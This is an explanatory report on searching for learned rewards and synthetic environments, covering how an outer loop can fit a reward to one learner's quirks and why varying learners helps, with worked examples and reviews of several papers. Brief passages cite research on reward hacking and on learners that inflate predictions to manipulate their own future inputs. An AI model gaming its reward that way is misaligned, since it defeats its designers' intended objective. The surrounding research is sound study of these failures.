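# Training learned rewards and synthetic environments on varied learners

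## How a learned reward can fit one learner too closely

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action, and the environment returns a new state and a number, the reward. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy. Training adjusts the policy to increase the return, the sum of rewards over time. A person usually writes the reward function, but a computer can also search for one.

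Designers search for reward functions because one that matches the task exactly can be hard to learn from. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) gave an early demonstration in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, using a simulated animal on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. The animal's fitness goes up by one on every step when it is not hungry, and it cannot eat while thirsty. They tried 3,240 reward functions. Rewarding the animal only for not being hungry did very poorly. The best reward function subtracted 0.05 when the animal was hungry and thirsty but only 0.01 when it was hungry and not thirsty, although drinking adds nothing to fitness by itself.

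An automated search of this kind has two nested loops. The inner loop trains an agent, called the inner learner, from scratch on a candidate reward. The outer loop tests the trained learner on the real task and uses the return it earns there as the designer's score. It then changes the candidate reward to raise that score, and the inner loop trains a new learner on the result. The search can produce a learned intrinsic reward, which replaces the task's own reward or adds to it. A neural network that computes this reward while the real environment supplies the states is called a reward network. The search can also produce a synthetic environment, a network that generates both the states and the rewards.

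The outer loop measures a reward only through an inner learner, so it will keep a reward that raises the designer's score because of a peculiarity of that learner, such as taking small steps or stopping training early. A reward feature that works this way is a learner-specific exploit, and it may be useless or harmful with another learner. The proposed remedy is to vary the learners during the search. *Learning Synthetic Environments and Reward Networks for Reinforcement Learning* (Ferreira, Nierhoff and colleagues, 2022) tests this directly for one kind of variation, in hyperparameters.

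### What can differ between two learners

Hyperparameters are the settings that a person chooses before training starts. Q-learning, the algorithm that Singh and colleagues used, shows what they do. It keeps a table Q(s, a) that estimates the future return of taking action a in state s. After each step it adjusts one entry, using the reward r and the next state s′:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, b) ]

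The maximum is taken over the actions b available in the next state. The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and the discount factor γ sets how heavily future rewards count. A third hyperparameter, ε, is the fraction of steps on which the agent acts at random. Replacing the table with a neural network adds two more hyperparameters, the size of each training batch and the network's architecture (the number and width of its layers). The computer draws the network's initial weights at random from a seed.

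Most of the recurring algorithms in these experiments belong to one of two families. The first learns values and uses them to choose actions. SARSA works like Q-learning but updates its estimates using the value of the action the agent actually takes next, instead of the best one. DQN replaces Q-learning's table of values with a neural network and trains it on stored experience. DDQN, or double DQN, picks the next action with one network and values it with another, because taking the maximum of the estimated values tends to overestimate. Dueling DDQN uses a network that separately estimates how good a state is and how much each action adds.

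The second family is actor-critic algorithms, which train a policy (the actor) with the help of a value estimate (the critic). PPO limits how far the policy can move in one update. DDPG is made for continuous actions such as motor forces. Its policy outputs one definite action, and training shifts that action toward actions with higher estimated value. TD3 modifies DDPG by using the lower of two critics' estimates and updating the policy less often. SAC adds a bonus for keeping the policy random.

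### The optimal reward problem

Singh and colleagues stated the general problem for a given agent, fitness function and distribution of environments. The optimal reward function is the one that gives the highest expected fitness when that agent learns from it in an environment drawn from the distribution. The agent stays the same across environments. Recent work still often assumes a single learner. For example, *MLREF* (2026), a paper on reward design with language models, defines a reward design problem by an environment, a set of candidate rewards, a fitness function and one learning algorithm.

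Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, let one feature of the learner vary, namely its starting point. Write η for the parameters of the reward, θ₀ for the initial policy and T for the task. Their outer loop maximises

J(η) = E [ G(η, θ₀, T) ], with θ₀ drawn from Θ and T drawn from p(T)

where Θ is a distribution of random initial policies, p(T) a distribution of tasks, and G the task reward that the learner collects. They sum G over the learner's whole lifetime, all its training episodes included, so a reward gets credit for fast learning as well as for a good final policy. They note that the return of the final episode could serve instead.

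Ferreira and colleagues write their version as one optimisation inside another. The outer problem chooses a synthetic environment to maximise a policy's return on the real task, and the inner problem defines that policy as the best possible one for the synthetic environment. In practice, the inner loop runs one particular algorithm for a limited number of episodes, and learner-specific exploits come from the difference between the policy the learner has when training stops and the optimum in the formula. If every learner reached that optimum, there would be little room for such exploits, because the learners' policies could differ only in ways that made them equally good for the synthetic environment.

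The two main ways to run the outer loop are meta-gradients and evolution strategies. Meta-gradient methods apply the chain rule through the inner learner's updates to calculate how a small change in the reward would have changed the resulting policy and its score. A full calculation would run back through thousands of updates, which Zheng and colleagues call infeasible, so they stop after a fixed number and train a second network to estimate the remaining return. Evolution strategies don't use these derivatives. Ferreira and colleagues add random noise to the parameters of the synthetic environment to make 16 variants, train a fresh agent on each, test each agent for ten episodes on the real task, and move the parameters towards the variants whose agents scored well.

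The researchers chose an evolution strategy partly because it does not depend on which agent is trained in the inner loop, and partly because meta-gradients can be computationally demanding and unstable. The first reason matters most for varied learners, because an evolution strategy needs only a score from each learner, so the outer loop can mix algorithms that do not share a differentiable update.

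### An illustration with two gradient steps

The following example is an invented illustration, small enough to solve by hand. An action is a single number a, and the designer wants a = 1. The outer loop may choose any reward of the form

R(a) = −(k/2)(a − b)²

where b is the place of the peak and k its steepness. The inner learner starts at a = 0 and takes two gradient steps of size s. Each step multiplies its distance from the peak by 1 − sk, so it finishes at b(1 − (1 − sk)²).

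With the reward k = 1, b = 4/3, a single learner with s = 0.5 halves its distance to the peak at each step, moving from 0 to 2/3 and then to 1. The designer's score is perfect, but the peak is in the wrong place, and the learner ends at the right point only because it runs out of steps. With the same reward, a learner with s = 1 jumps to the peak at 4/3 on its first step and stays there.

The outer loop could have found a better reward, with k = 2 and b = 1. This reward peaks where it should, and the s = 0.5 learner reaches the peak in one step. But with this learner alone, the designer's score is the same for both rewards, because there is only one equation for the two unknowns, k and b.

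If both learners, s = 0.5 and s = 1, must land on 1, the two resulting equations force (1 − 0.5k)² = (1 − k)². The only useful solution is k = 4/3, which gives b = 9/8 and removes the exploit that depended on s = 0.5. At each step, the slower learner covers two thirds of its remaining distance to b and the faster one overshoots b by a third of its remaining distance, so both are at exactly 1 after two steps.

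The reward still peaks in the wrong place, at 1.125, because it compensates for both learners stopping after two steps. A learner trained to convergence ends at 1.125, and one with s = 0.25 reaches only 0.625 in two steps. Even the two learners from the search miss the target if they take a third step, with the first moving to 1.083 and the second to 1.167. Varying the step size would not reveal that the reward depends on the two-step budget, as long as every learner in the search has that budget.

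A similar problem occurred in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025), which corrected flawed hand-written rewards using preferences between pairs of behaviours. The researchers then trained new policies on the corrected rewards for longer than the policies used during the correction. The extra training helped in a simulated pandemic but made the policy worse in a blood-glucose task, and they advise training for the same number of steps as during the repair. Their method differs from the example because it compares behaviours and does not maximise a trained learner's score, but both depend on a shared training length.

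Adding the converged learner to the search removes the budget exploit. That learner lands on b whatever k is, so b must equal 1 for it to be exact. The two-step learners with s = 0.5 and s = 1 then fall short of 1 by (1 − 0.5k)² and (1 − k)² respectively, which cannot both be zero. Setting k = 2 takes the s = 0.5 learner exactly to 1 but leaves the s = 1 learner back at 0. The highest value both can reach with the same k is 0.889, at k = 4/3. The first learner had a perfect score when the search included no other learner, so making the reward work more widely lowers that learner's score.

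### Averaging, worst cases and rotation

Zheng and colleagues' expectation extends to whole learners without much trouble. Let A be the algorithm, h its hyperparameters and m the network architecture, and draw all of them along with the task:

J(η) = E [ G(η, T, A, h, m, θ₀) ]

The initial weights θ₀ come last because their number and shape depend on the architecture. The distribution over A, h and m is the learner population. The designer chooses it, and it determines how much a point lost with one algorithm counts against a point gained with another.

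Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) found in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* that the best reward depends on the learner. They define both optimality and overfitting over a distribution of learning contexts, each of which combines an algorithm, its hyperparameters and an environment. A reward overfits a sample of contexts if some other reward does worse on the sample but better over the full distribution. In the illustration, the reward k = 1, b = 4/3 overfits the s = 0.5 learner by this test, because the reward k = 4/3, b = 1 takes that learner only to 0.889 but does far better on average across all three learners.

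Maximising the average score can still leave a few learners with poor results. If the three learners have equal weight and the designer's score is minus the squared distance from 1, the average is highest at about k = 1.31, b = 1.074, and the converged learner lands furthest from 1. If the outer loop instead maximises the worst learner's score, it picks k = 4/3, b = 18/17, and all three land 0.059 from 1. The table gives the landing points, including those for a learner with s = 0.25 that no search used.

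| Reward chosen for | k | b | s = 0.25 | s = 0.5 | s = 1 | Converged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0.5 alone | 1 | 4/3 | 0.583 | 1 | 1.333 | 1.333 |
| s = 0.5 and s = 1 | 4/3 | 9/8 | 0.625 | 1 | 1 | 1.125 |
| All three, converged one exact | 4/3 | 1 | 0.556 | 0.889 | 0.889 | 1 |
| All three, best average | 1.31 | 1.074 | 0.588 | 0.946 | 0.971 | 1.074 |
| All three, best worst case | 4/3 | 18/17 | 0.588 | 0.941 | 0.941 | 1.059 |

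Neither compromise does anything much for the slow learner that the search left out.

Research on machine teaching, where a teacher picks training examples for a known learner, has made the same distinction. *No Learner Left Behind* (Zhu, Liu and Lopes, 2017) adopts the worst-case criterion for a teacher who must give every learner the same training set. *Iterative Classroom Teaching* (Yeo, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2018) treats both criteria for gradient-descent learners that differ in learning rate and starting point. Its arithmetic is close to that of the illustration. An example of magnitude g multiplies a learner's error along one direction by 1 − ηg², where η is now the learning rate, so g² corresponds to k. The teacher has to keep ηg² at 2 or below for every learner, so the fastest learner limits the magnitude of the examples the class can receive, and slow learners need more examples.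 Yeo and colleagues suggest splitting the class into groups whose learning rates lie within a factor of two of each other.

Their teacher can still bring every learner to the target, because it labels each example correctly, which corresponds to fixing b = 1, and keeps giving examples until the errors are small. An outer loop lacks both safeguards if it can move the peak and its learners stop after a fixed budget.

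A reward can also be scored by its best case, as Singh and colleagues did. They tested each candidate reward on a coarse grid of learning rates and exploration rates and kept the highest fitness, so a reward needed only one favourable setting to score well. By that criterion, the first row of the table would count as perfect, even with all three learners in the search.

Rotation is more a procedure than a criterion. The outer loop works with one or a few learners at a time and keeps swapping them. When the outer loop takes small steps, its changes add up to roughly what averaging would give. When it takes large steps, the reward can keep shifting to fit whichever learner came last. For example, with k held at 1, the s = 0.5 learner needs b = 4/3 and the s = 1 learner needs b = 1, so an outer loop that solved for each in turn would alternate between these values forever.

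Dataset distillation, which condenses a large training set into a few synthetic examples, often rotates through several models. *Dataset Distillation using Neural Feature Regression* (2022) keeps a diverse pool of models, where earlier methods trained and reset a single one. *Embarassingly Simple Dataset Distillation* (2023) explains that looping through many randomly initialised models narrows the mismatch between the model used in the search and the one that finally trains on the data. *Improve Cross-Architecture Generalization on Dataset Distillation* (2024) draws a new architecture from a pool at each restart, with set probabilities. One "main model" is much more likely to be drawn than the rest, so the average over learners is weighted towards it. The other models have to resemble it, which limits how different the learners can be.

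Rotating learners between environments does not always prevent unwanted behaviour. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studied outer loops that select among learners, whereas the outer loops in this report select among rewards. In one test, the intended behaviour was to predict zero for two random quantities, but an inflated prediction for one made the other easier to predict later. Learners trained by gradient descent alone made the intended predictions. Inflated predictions often appeared when an outer loop replaced the least successful learners with copies of the most successful. Krueger and colleagues then moved learners between copies of the environment, so that a learner no longer benefited from its own earlier actions. This reduced the unwanted behaviour to near its usual level in the simple tests, but did not work well in a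 simulated news recommender.

### How unseen is an unseen learner

An unseen learner differs in some stated way from every learner in the search, and the kind of difference matters. The smallest difference is a new seed, which changes the initial weights but keeps the algorithm and settings. A learned reward can fail even then. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) learned rewards from comparisons between pairs of behaviours while a SAC agent trained alongside. They then froze each reward and trained new agents on it with the same algorithm. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, training the original agent for longer during reward learning raised its own return but lowered that of the new agents.

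They tentatively suggest that a well-trained agent supplies comparisons mostly among good runs, so the reward is unreliable for the clumsy behaviour of new agents. They saw no significant effect of this kind in small grid worlds. The corrected rewards of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues still worked with new seeds. When an outer loop starts each inner learner from new random weights, the search already includes this kind of variation, so a new seed is a weak test of what the search produces.

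The next case is a new setting inside the range used in the search, such as a learning rate between two that the outer loop has tried. Ferreira and colleagues say that their hyperparameter tests are of this kind and do not show whether a synthetic environment works beyond the known ranges. Training can still fail inside the range if the search tried only a few points. In the illustration, the reward fitted to s = 0.5 and s = 1 sends a learner with s = 0.75 straight to the false peak at 1.125.

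A setting outside the range is harder to handle, and the error can grow quickly. With the same reward, a learner with s = 0.25 stops at 0.625, and one with s = 1.5 overshoots on the first step and returns to 0 on the second. Training length is also a setting that can fall outside the range, and it is easy to overlook because experimenters often fix one budget for all learners.

A new architecture changes what the learner can represent and how it generalises across states. *Improve Cross-Architecture Generalization on Dataset Distillation* makes the common criticism that examples distilled with one architecture work very well for that architecture and less well for others.

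The last kind of new learner comes from a different algorithm family, which uses a different rule to turn rewards into behaviour. Zheng and colleagues gave Q-learning agents a reward that had been trained on actor-critic learners. Ferreira and colleagues trained synthetic environments with DDQN and tested them on Dueling DDQN and TD3. Both count as "unseen agents", but TD3 differs much more from DDQN. Dueling DDQN keeps DDQN's learning rule and rearranges the network, whereas TD3 is an actor-critic method that they had to adapt to handle the discrete actions in their tasks.

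## Intrinsic rewards trained on many random initial policies

In 2020, Zheng and colleagues trained a reward on learners that all used the same actor-critic algorithm and network architecture. Only the task and the policy's random initial weights changed between lifetimes. They then gave the learned reward to Q-learning agents. Their transfer tests show how well a reward trained on such similar learners works with other kinds.

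### How the outer loop trains the reward

In each lifetime, the learner updates its policy using only the intrinsic reward, not the task reward. When the lifetime ends, the outer loop discards the policy and keeps the reward network.

The reward network is recurrent, meaning that it has a memory that carries over from step to step, and this memory lasts for the whole lifetime. Its inputs are the states, actions and task rewards so far, with a marker for the end of each episode. The network can therefore reward the same move differently in the first episode and the fortieth. The policy has no such memory, and its behaviour changes between episodes only through updates to its weights. If an object turns out to be worth little, the reward network can store that fact and discourage later visits.

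To improve the reward, the outer loop follows the gradient

∂J/∂η = E [ Gₜ · ∂ log π(aₜ | sₜ)/∂θₜ · ∂θₜ/∂η ]

Here θₜ denotes the policy's weights at step t, π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability they give to the action taken, and Gₜ is the task reward the learner collects from step t until the end of its lifetime. The last factor measures how the weights would have differed under a slightly different intrinsic reward. If a change in the intrinsic reward would have made an action more likely, and high returns followed that action, the outer loop moves the intrinsic reward in that direction.

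Zheng and colleagues cut off the calculation of ∂θₜ/∂η after five updates. In their smallest test world, the learner updates its policy every four steps, so the gradient covers 20 steps of a lifetime that can last up to 500. In the largest, it covers 80 steps of up to 500,000.

The network that estimates the remaining return, called the lifetime value function V, is recurrent too. It stands in for everything after the next n steps:

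Gₜ ≈ rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₜ₊ₙ + γⁿV(history up to step t+n)

With this estimate, a reward can get credit for exploration that hurts performance at first but helps many episodes later. However, the gradient leaves out how rewards given more than five updates ago shaped the current policy. This favours rewards that take effect within a few updates, and how much a learner's policy changes in that time depends on its learning rate.

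The outer loop updates the reward 200,000 times, each time averaging the gradient over 64 parallel lifetimes, each with its own task and initial policy. The reward is therefore trained on very many initial policies, but with only one learning algorithm and one set of hyperparameters.

### Four grid worlds

Zheng and colleagues trained a separate reward for each of four grid worlds. In the table, SGD takes plain gradient steps, and Adam rescales each step.

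| Grid world | Task | Lifetime | Learner's optimiser and learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty Rooms | Find an invisible goal, which moves only between lifetimes | 200 episodes of up to 100 steps | SGD, 0.1 |
| Random ABC | Go to one of three objects, with new values in each lifetime: A from −1 to 1, B from −0.5 to 0, C from 0 to 0.5 | 50 episodes of up to 10 steps | SGD, 0.1 |
| Key-Box | Collect a key, then open one of three boxes with values as in Random ABC | 5,000 episodes of up to 100 steps | Adam, 0.001 |
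| Non-stationary ABC | Go to one of three objects; A and C are worth 1 and −1 and swap values every 250 episodes | 1,000 episodes of up to 10 steps | SGD, 0.1 |

The learners used Adam in the Key-Box search and SGD in the other three, so the switch to Adam added no variety within any single search.

The researchers then trained new agents on each finished reward and averaged the results over 30 seeds. In Empty Rooms, agents learned faster with the learned reward than with the task reward or with a bonus for rarely visited states. The learned reward encouraged them to visit new places until they found the goal, and then to go straight back to it. The bonus for rare states kept encouraging exploration even after they had found the goal.

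In Random ABC, agents came close to a hand-designed strategy that tries A and C once each and then sticks with the better one. In Key-Box, agents trained on the task reward never learned to open a box, while those with the learned reward did nearly as well as possible.

The reward for Non-stationary ABC turned negative a few episodes before A and C swapped values. This made the policy more random just in time for the change, and the agents recovered quickly.

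Agents did much worse with a reward network that received only the current step than with the recurrent one, which could remember earlier steps. Scoring rewards by the return of single episodes instead of the whole lifetime also hurt performance in every world except Empty Rooms, because it penalised a first visit to an object that turned out to be bad.

The comparisons with the task reward and the exploration bonuses are somewhat uneven, since neither carries anything over from earlier lifetimes, while the learned reward already encodes the task's structure from a very long search. Policies can carry over such knowledge too, so the researchers also compared their method with two that transfer policies.

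### New actions and a new algorithm

MAML learns initial policy weights that can be adapted to a new task in a few updates. RL² trains a recurrent policy over whole lifetimes, so it adapts to a new task through its memory. On the original tasks, RL² did better than the learned reward because its policy could already navigate the grid, while an agent with the learned reward started with random moves. The learned reward did better than MAML and eventually did about as well as RL².

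The researchers then changed the agents, using Random ABC for all the tests. In one test, they swapped left with right and up with down. Agents trained from scratch on the learned reward still did well, but the MAML and RL² policies did poorly. In another test, they added four diagonal moves. The learned reward remained useful, but the MAML and RL² policies could not be used because they had no outputs for the new moves.

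Zheng and colleagues explain that the reward depends on how the agent's state changes and not on which action it takes. If so, the agents with swapped actions are hardly new learners. A random policy network has one output for each action, and the weights of every output are drawn in the same way. Swapping the labels "left" and "right" therefore turns one random network into another that was equally likely. The agent with swapped actions begins with the same range of behaviour and makes the same kinds of updates, so on average it must learn as well as the original.

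This argument does not depend on varied algorithms or architectures. It does not even depend on random initial policies, because a single starting network with all-zero output weights would have the same symmetry. The good result with swapped actions is therefore not evidence that varied learners make a reward more general.

A trained policy lacks this symmetry, so swapping the action labels makes it move the wrong way. But MAML and RL² were also never trained with swapped actions. RL² has a memory, so if the actions had been reassigned in every training lifetime, its policy might have learned to work out what each one did. The comparison shows that a policy trained with one assignment of actions depends on it, but not that policies cannot generalise to new assignments.

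The diagonal moves are a harder test because they take the agent between cells in ways that did not occur in the reward network's training. The formal definition of the history includes the agent's actions, so the reward could depend on them. But a network with one input for each of the four original moves would have no input for a diagonal one. The explanation therefore holds only if the reward used in this test left out the actions or ignored them.

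Only the remaining test, with Q-learning agents, changes the learning rule. The researchers compared agents trained on the learned reward with agents trained on the task reward, and the learned reward was also useful here. This is evidence that the reward transfers between algorithm families, since the search had included only one.

It is also an easy case, because the room has only 25 cells and an episode lasts at most ten steps. The reward mainly has to indicate which of three objects to visit next, and nearly any working algorithm can learn from that. The reward network's memory probably helps too. If a Q-learning agent takes longer to reach C than an actor-critic agent would, a reward that depends on whether the agent has visited C can keep steering it there until it arrives. The fixed reward in the two-step illustration could not adjust in this way.

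For comparison, the researchers could also have trained a second reward on learners that all started from the same policy. They did not, so it is unclear how much the random initial weights contributed to transfer.

### Does a reward capture "what" and a policy "how"?

Zheng and colleagues conclude from these tests that a learned reward captures "what" an agent should strive to do, while a policy captures "how" to do it. In their account, knowledge of "what" affects behaviour more slowly because it works only through learning, but it should still apply if the agent's body or algorithm changes.

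Key-Box fits this account well. An agent needs the key before it can open a box, whatever its learning rule, so a reward for picking up the key should help almost any learner. The researchers did not run their transfer tests in Key-Box, but there is little reason to expect this part of the reward not to transfer.

The task reward already specifies what to do. The learned reward outperforms it by adding guidance, which the outer loop optimised for its effect on particular learners. Some of that guidance may depend on how quickly those learners learn. In Non-stationary ABC, the learned reward turns negative a few episodes before the swap, which warns the learner to give up its old behaviour. The best timing for this warning depends on how long the learner takes to change. A faster learner would abandon the good object too soon and lose reward, and a slower one would still be visiting it after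 the swap. The warning may well be a learner-specific exploit, and a test with other learning rates would show whether it is.

The size of the rewards could cause a similar problem. In a plain policy-gradient update, doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling the learning rate. The outer loop can therefore compensate for a low learning rate by making the rewards larger, much as the steepness k compensated for the step size s in the illustration. The reward network's output cannot exceed about 1.57, which limits this compensation but does not rule it out.

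Q-learning may be a poor way to detect such an exploit. If a Q-learning agent's table of values starts at zero, doubling all rewards doubles all the values and leaves their order unchanged, so the agent picks the same actions. An actor-critic learner with ten times the learning rate could be a harder test, even though it belongs to the same family as the learners in the search.

The "what" and "how" distinction therefore describes what can transfer but does not guarantee that it will. A reward can encode facts about the task that help every learner, along with timing and scale that suit one kind of learner, and the designer's score during the search does not distinguish between them.

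### A predecessor that never changed learners

The 2020 method grew out of LIRPG, which Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018) designed in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* to help a single agent during a single lifetime. LIRPG trains the policy and the intrinsic reward together. In each round, it updates the policy to increase the sum of task reward and intrinsic reward. It then works out how the intrinsic reward affected that one update and adjusts the intrinsic reward to increase the task reward alone.

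The researchers tested LIRPG on 15 Atari games with A2C, an actor-critic algorithm. It improved on plain A2C in all of them, and by more than 10% in nine. These figures slightly overstate LIRPG's advantage, because the researchers searched over up to 24 combinations of its own settings and reported the best results, while plain A2C ran with its default settings. They also tested LIRPG with PPO on five simulated bodies learning to move, with the task reward delayed by up to 20 steps. LIRPG improved performance on four bodies and hurt it on the fifth, a four-legged "ant". They did not tune LIRPG for individual bodies.

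The experiments use both A2C and PPO but do not test transfer between them. Each agent learned its own reward while training, and no new agent trained on a finished reward. A LIRPG reward might not transfer well anyway, because it is a direct function of the observation and the action. In the Atari version, the network has a separate output for each action, so swapping the left and right actions would give each one the reward learned for the other.

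LIRPG also shows why a meta-gradient search tends to stay within one family of algorithms. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) points out that updates like LIRPG's apply only to policy-gradient agents, and derives a simplified update that works with any reinforcement learning agent. The 2020 method uses the same kind of update as LIRPG, so adding Q-learning agents would have taken more than drawing a different algorithm at the start of a lifetime.

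### A black-box search that could have mixed algorithms

*Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards* (Pappalardo, Santos and Ramele, 2024) treats the reward network as a second agent whose actions are the rewards it gives to learners. PPO trains this agent to increase the task reward that learners collect over their lifetimes. The process by which a learner turns rewards into behaviour is part of the second agent's environment, so the outer loop needs no derivatives through the learner's updates. The drawback is a noisier signal about which rewards helped.

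The tasks use a simulated robot arm. In the simpler tests, the arm has to reach a point, close a door or press a button, with 50 variations of each task for training and 50 more for testing. Every lifetime starts with a new random policy, which gets just 4,000 steps of training data. The outer loop scores the learners with detailed, hand-designed task rewards, but the finished reward network receives only a sparse signal of success or failure.

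New policies trained with the learned reward succeeded far more often than policies trained directly on the detailed rewards, and they did as well on test variations as on training ones. Training on the sparse signal alone achieved almost nothing. The researchers then trained a reward on ten types of task and tested it on five others, such as opening a drawer or pulling a lever. This reward improved random policies on the new types, but success rates were much lower than on the training types. They ran three seeds for each learned reward, a tenth of the number in the grid-world study.

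These results cover new tasks, but every learner, in both the search and the tests, used PPO with the same hyperparameters and network architecture. Pappalardo and colleagues argue that learned rewards can be used directly in any standard reinforcement learning algorithm, since all of them expect a reward. The reward network's output does fit any such algorithm, but its inputs include the probability that the policy assigned to the chosen action. DDPG's policy outputs a single definite action, so it has no such probability in the usual sense.

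The short lifetime is another possible source of overfitting. The learner makes only two rounds of PPO updates, each on four episodes of data, and the outer loop scores every reward with that same amount of training. As with the two gradient steps in the illustration, the scores don't measure whether a reward would still work if training continued.

The researchers also tried learning the advantage instead of the reward. The advantage measures how much better an action is than the policy's average, and PPO normally calculates it from rewards. The learned advantage did slightly better than the learned reward, though the difference was statistically significant only for pressing a button and for the ten training types. Learning the advantage replaces more of the learner's own algorithm, so fewer kinds of learner could use it. For example, the standard Q-learning update doesn't use an advantage.

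### Later work on learned rewards

The Q-learning test is six years old, and more recent studies of learned rewards have mostly looked at other questions. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, cites it as a test of generalisation but trains only PPO learners. *Meta-Learning and Synthetic Data for Automated Pretraining and Finetuning* (2025) tests reward networks on unseen agents, but those networks were evolved without meta-gradients.

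Chu (2026) learned an extra reward term for training a language model and used it with PPO and two related algorithms, GRPO and DAPO (*Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). A judge model compared the trained model's answers with reference answers. The extra term raised the trained model's win rate from 78.6% to 85.2% with PPO, from 84.3% to 90.8% with GRPO and from 86.9% to 90.8% with DAPO.

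This is only weak evidence about learner-specific exploits. Chu fitted the reward term to pairs of better and worse answers, without training learners on it and scoring them, so the search could not exploit any learner's peculiarities. All three algorithms also started from the same language model and are policy-gradient methods.

*Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues, 2026) scores rewards by training learners, but starts with a PPO agent already trained on the task reward instead of random initial policies. In each of up to 100 rounds, the method briefly trains 60 copies of the current agent, each on a different reward, and the most successful copy becomes the starting point for the next round. This saves a lot of computation, and the final agents performed better than the original when mass, friction or gravity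 changed. In a simulated hopping task, the average return on unseen variations rose from 622 to 1,674.

However, it was the final agent that improved, and the final reward may have contributed little to that. Usaratniwart and colleagues acknowledge that they have not separated the effect of the rewards from the effect of repeatedly choosing the best of many policies. Each reward also only had to help an agent that was already competent, so there is no reason to expect from the search that the final reward could train a random policy.

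## Synthetic training data made for fixed or random networks

Zheng and colleagues did not compare their reward with one trained from a single starting policy, but researchers who make synthetic training data have compared fixed and random starting networks. In most of these studies, the outer loop adjusts labelled examples instead of a reward, and scores them by how well a network trained on them does on real data.

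Wang, Torralba and colleagues (2018), in *Dataset Distillation*, condensed the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, into ten synthetic images, one per digit. A network trained on those ten classified 94% of the test digits correctly, against 99% after training on the full set. In the simplest version of the method, the network takes one gradient step:

θ₁ = θ₀ − α ∇ℓ(S, θ₀)

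Here θ₀ is the initial weights, S the synthetic images, ℓ the classification error and α the learning rate. The outer loop computes ℓ(X, θ₁), the error of the updated network on the real images X, and uses meta-gradients to adjust α and every pixel of S. Stronger versions take several steps on different synthetic images and go through the whole sequence more than once.

### One known start or many random ones

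Wang and colleagues ran the outer loop in a fixed version, which always starts the network from the same θ₀, and a random version, which averages the error over many random draws of θ₀. They also tried networks that had already learned one set of digits and had to adapt to another. USPS contains handwritten digits from mail, SVHN contains photographed house numbers, and CIFAR10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes. The table gives test accuracy in per cent with 100 synthetic images. The random column averages over networks not used in the outer loop.

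| Starting network | Real data | Fixed start | Random starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | MNIST | 96.6 | 79.5 |
| Untrained | CIFAR10 | 54.0 | 36.8 |
| Trained on MNIST | USPS | 97.9 | 95.4 |
| Trained on USPS | MNIST | 93.2 | 92.7 |
| Trained on SVHN | MNIST | 96.2 | 85.2 |

For untrained networks, accuracy is about 17 points lower with random starting weights than with fixed ones. On MNIST, training on the synthetic images is then barely better than training on the average image of each digit, which gives 77.1%.

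The fixed version scores higher, but its images work poorly from other starting weights. Many of them look like noise, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the images encoding the starting weights as well as the real data. The images for random starts show recognisable features, such as the outline of a ship.

Synthetic data may train a model correctly only from particular starting weights, as an invented example shows. A model multiplies each of its two inputs by a weight and predicts the sum. Both weights should be 1. They start at (0, 0), and training minimises half the squared error with a learning rate of 0.5. One synthetic example, with inputs (1, 1) and label 2, takes the weights to (1, 1) in a single step. From (1, 0), the same example takes them to (1.5, 0.5), where they stay because the prediction is now 2 and the error is zero. The label is correct, but it only fixes the sum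 of the weights. Training from (0, 0) reaches (1, 1) because the weights start equal and the example changes both by the same amount.

A second example with inputs (1, −1) and label 0 also determines the difference between the weights. With the gradient averaged over both examples and a learning rate of 1, one step takes the weights from any starting values to (1, 1). A model that already has these correct weights therefore stays unchanged, so further training does no harm.

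The same reasoning applies to the two-step reward illustration, where every learner began at a = 0. Suppose the search had used only the s = 0.5 learner but varied its starting point a₀. The learner finishes at b + (a₀ − b)(1 − 0.5k)², which equals 1 for every a₀ only if k = 2 and b = 1. Random starts alone would therefore have removed the false peak and the dependence on the two-step budget. The reward would still have depended on step size, because with k = 2, a learner with s = 1 that starts at 0 alternates between 0 and 2 forever.

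A few synthetic images can't train a real network from every possible set of starting weights, because the network has too many weights. Wang and colleagues prove that a linear model trained for one step needs at least as many synthetic examples as it has inputs, which means at least 784 for MNIST images. They conclude that a few images can work only if the starting networks respond to training in similar ways. The smaller losses in two of the three adaptation tests are consistent with this, since networks that have learned the same task are probably more alike than untrained ones.

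When a network's starting weights are fixed, learning the labels as well as the images makes it possible to train on even fewer images. *Soft-Label Dataset Distillation and Text Dataset Distillation* (2019) used learned labels that can each mix several classes. With fixed starting weights, it needed only five images for MNIST's ten digits to reach 90% of the accuracy from training on the full dataset.

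### Generative Teaching Networks

*Generative Teaching Networks* (Such, Rawal and colleagues, 2019) replaced the set of images with a generator, a network that turns random numbers and a class label into an image. Each outer step draws a new learner with fresh weights and new layer widths, but the same number and type of layers. On MNIST, for example, the first layer has between 32 and 128 filters and the second between 64 and 256. The learner trains on generated images for a few dozen steps, and the outer loop improves the generator using meta-gradients computed back through all of those steps.

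Such and colleagues then used the generator to search for CIFAR10 architectures. Such a search trains many candidates briefly and keeps the most promising. The generator had never trained on any of the candidates, which were larger than its five-layer learners and combined 11 kinds of operation. The researchers compared the candidates' ranking after 128 steps on generated images with their ranking after 100 passes through the real data. The rank correlation was 0.36 overall and 0.56 among the half that scored best on generated images. Ranking the candidates after three passes through the real data gave a correlation of 0.52.

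The best of 800 candidates chosen this way had a final error of 3.84%, against 3.88% for a search that used real data and took about 15 times as much computing time. So the generated images were useful for architectures quite unlike the learners in the outer loop. The low overall correlation could come from a poor fit between images and architectures or from the very short training. Both image generators had learners of varied width, so there is no way to tell how much the variation contributed.

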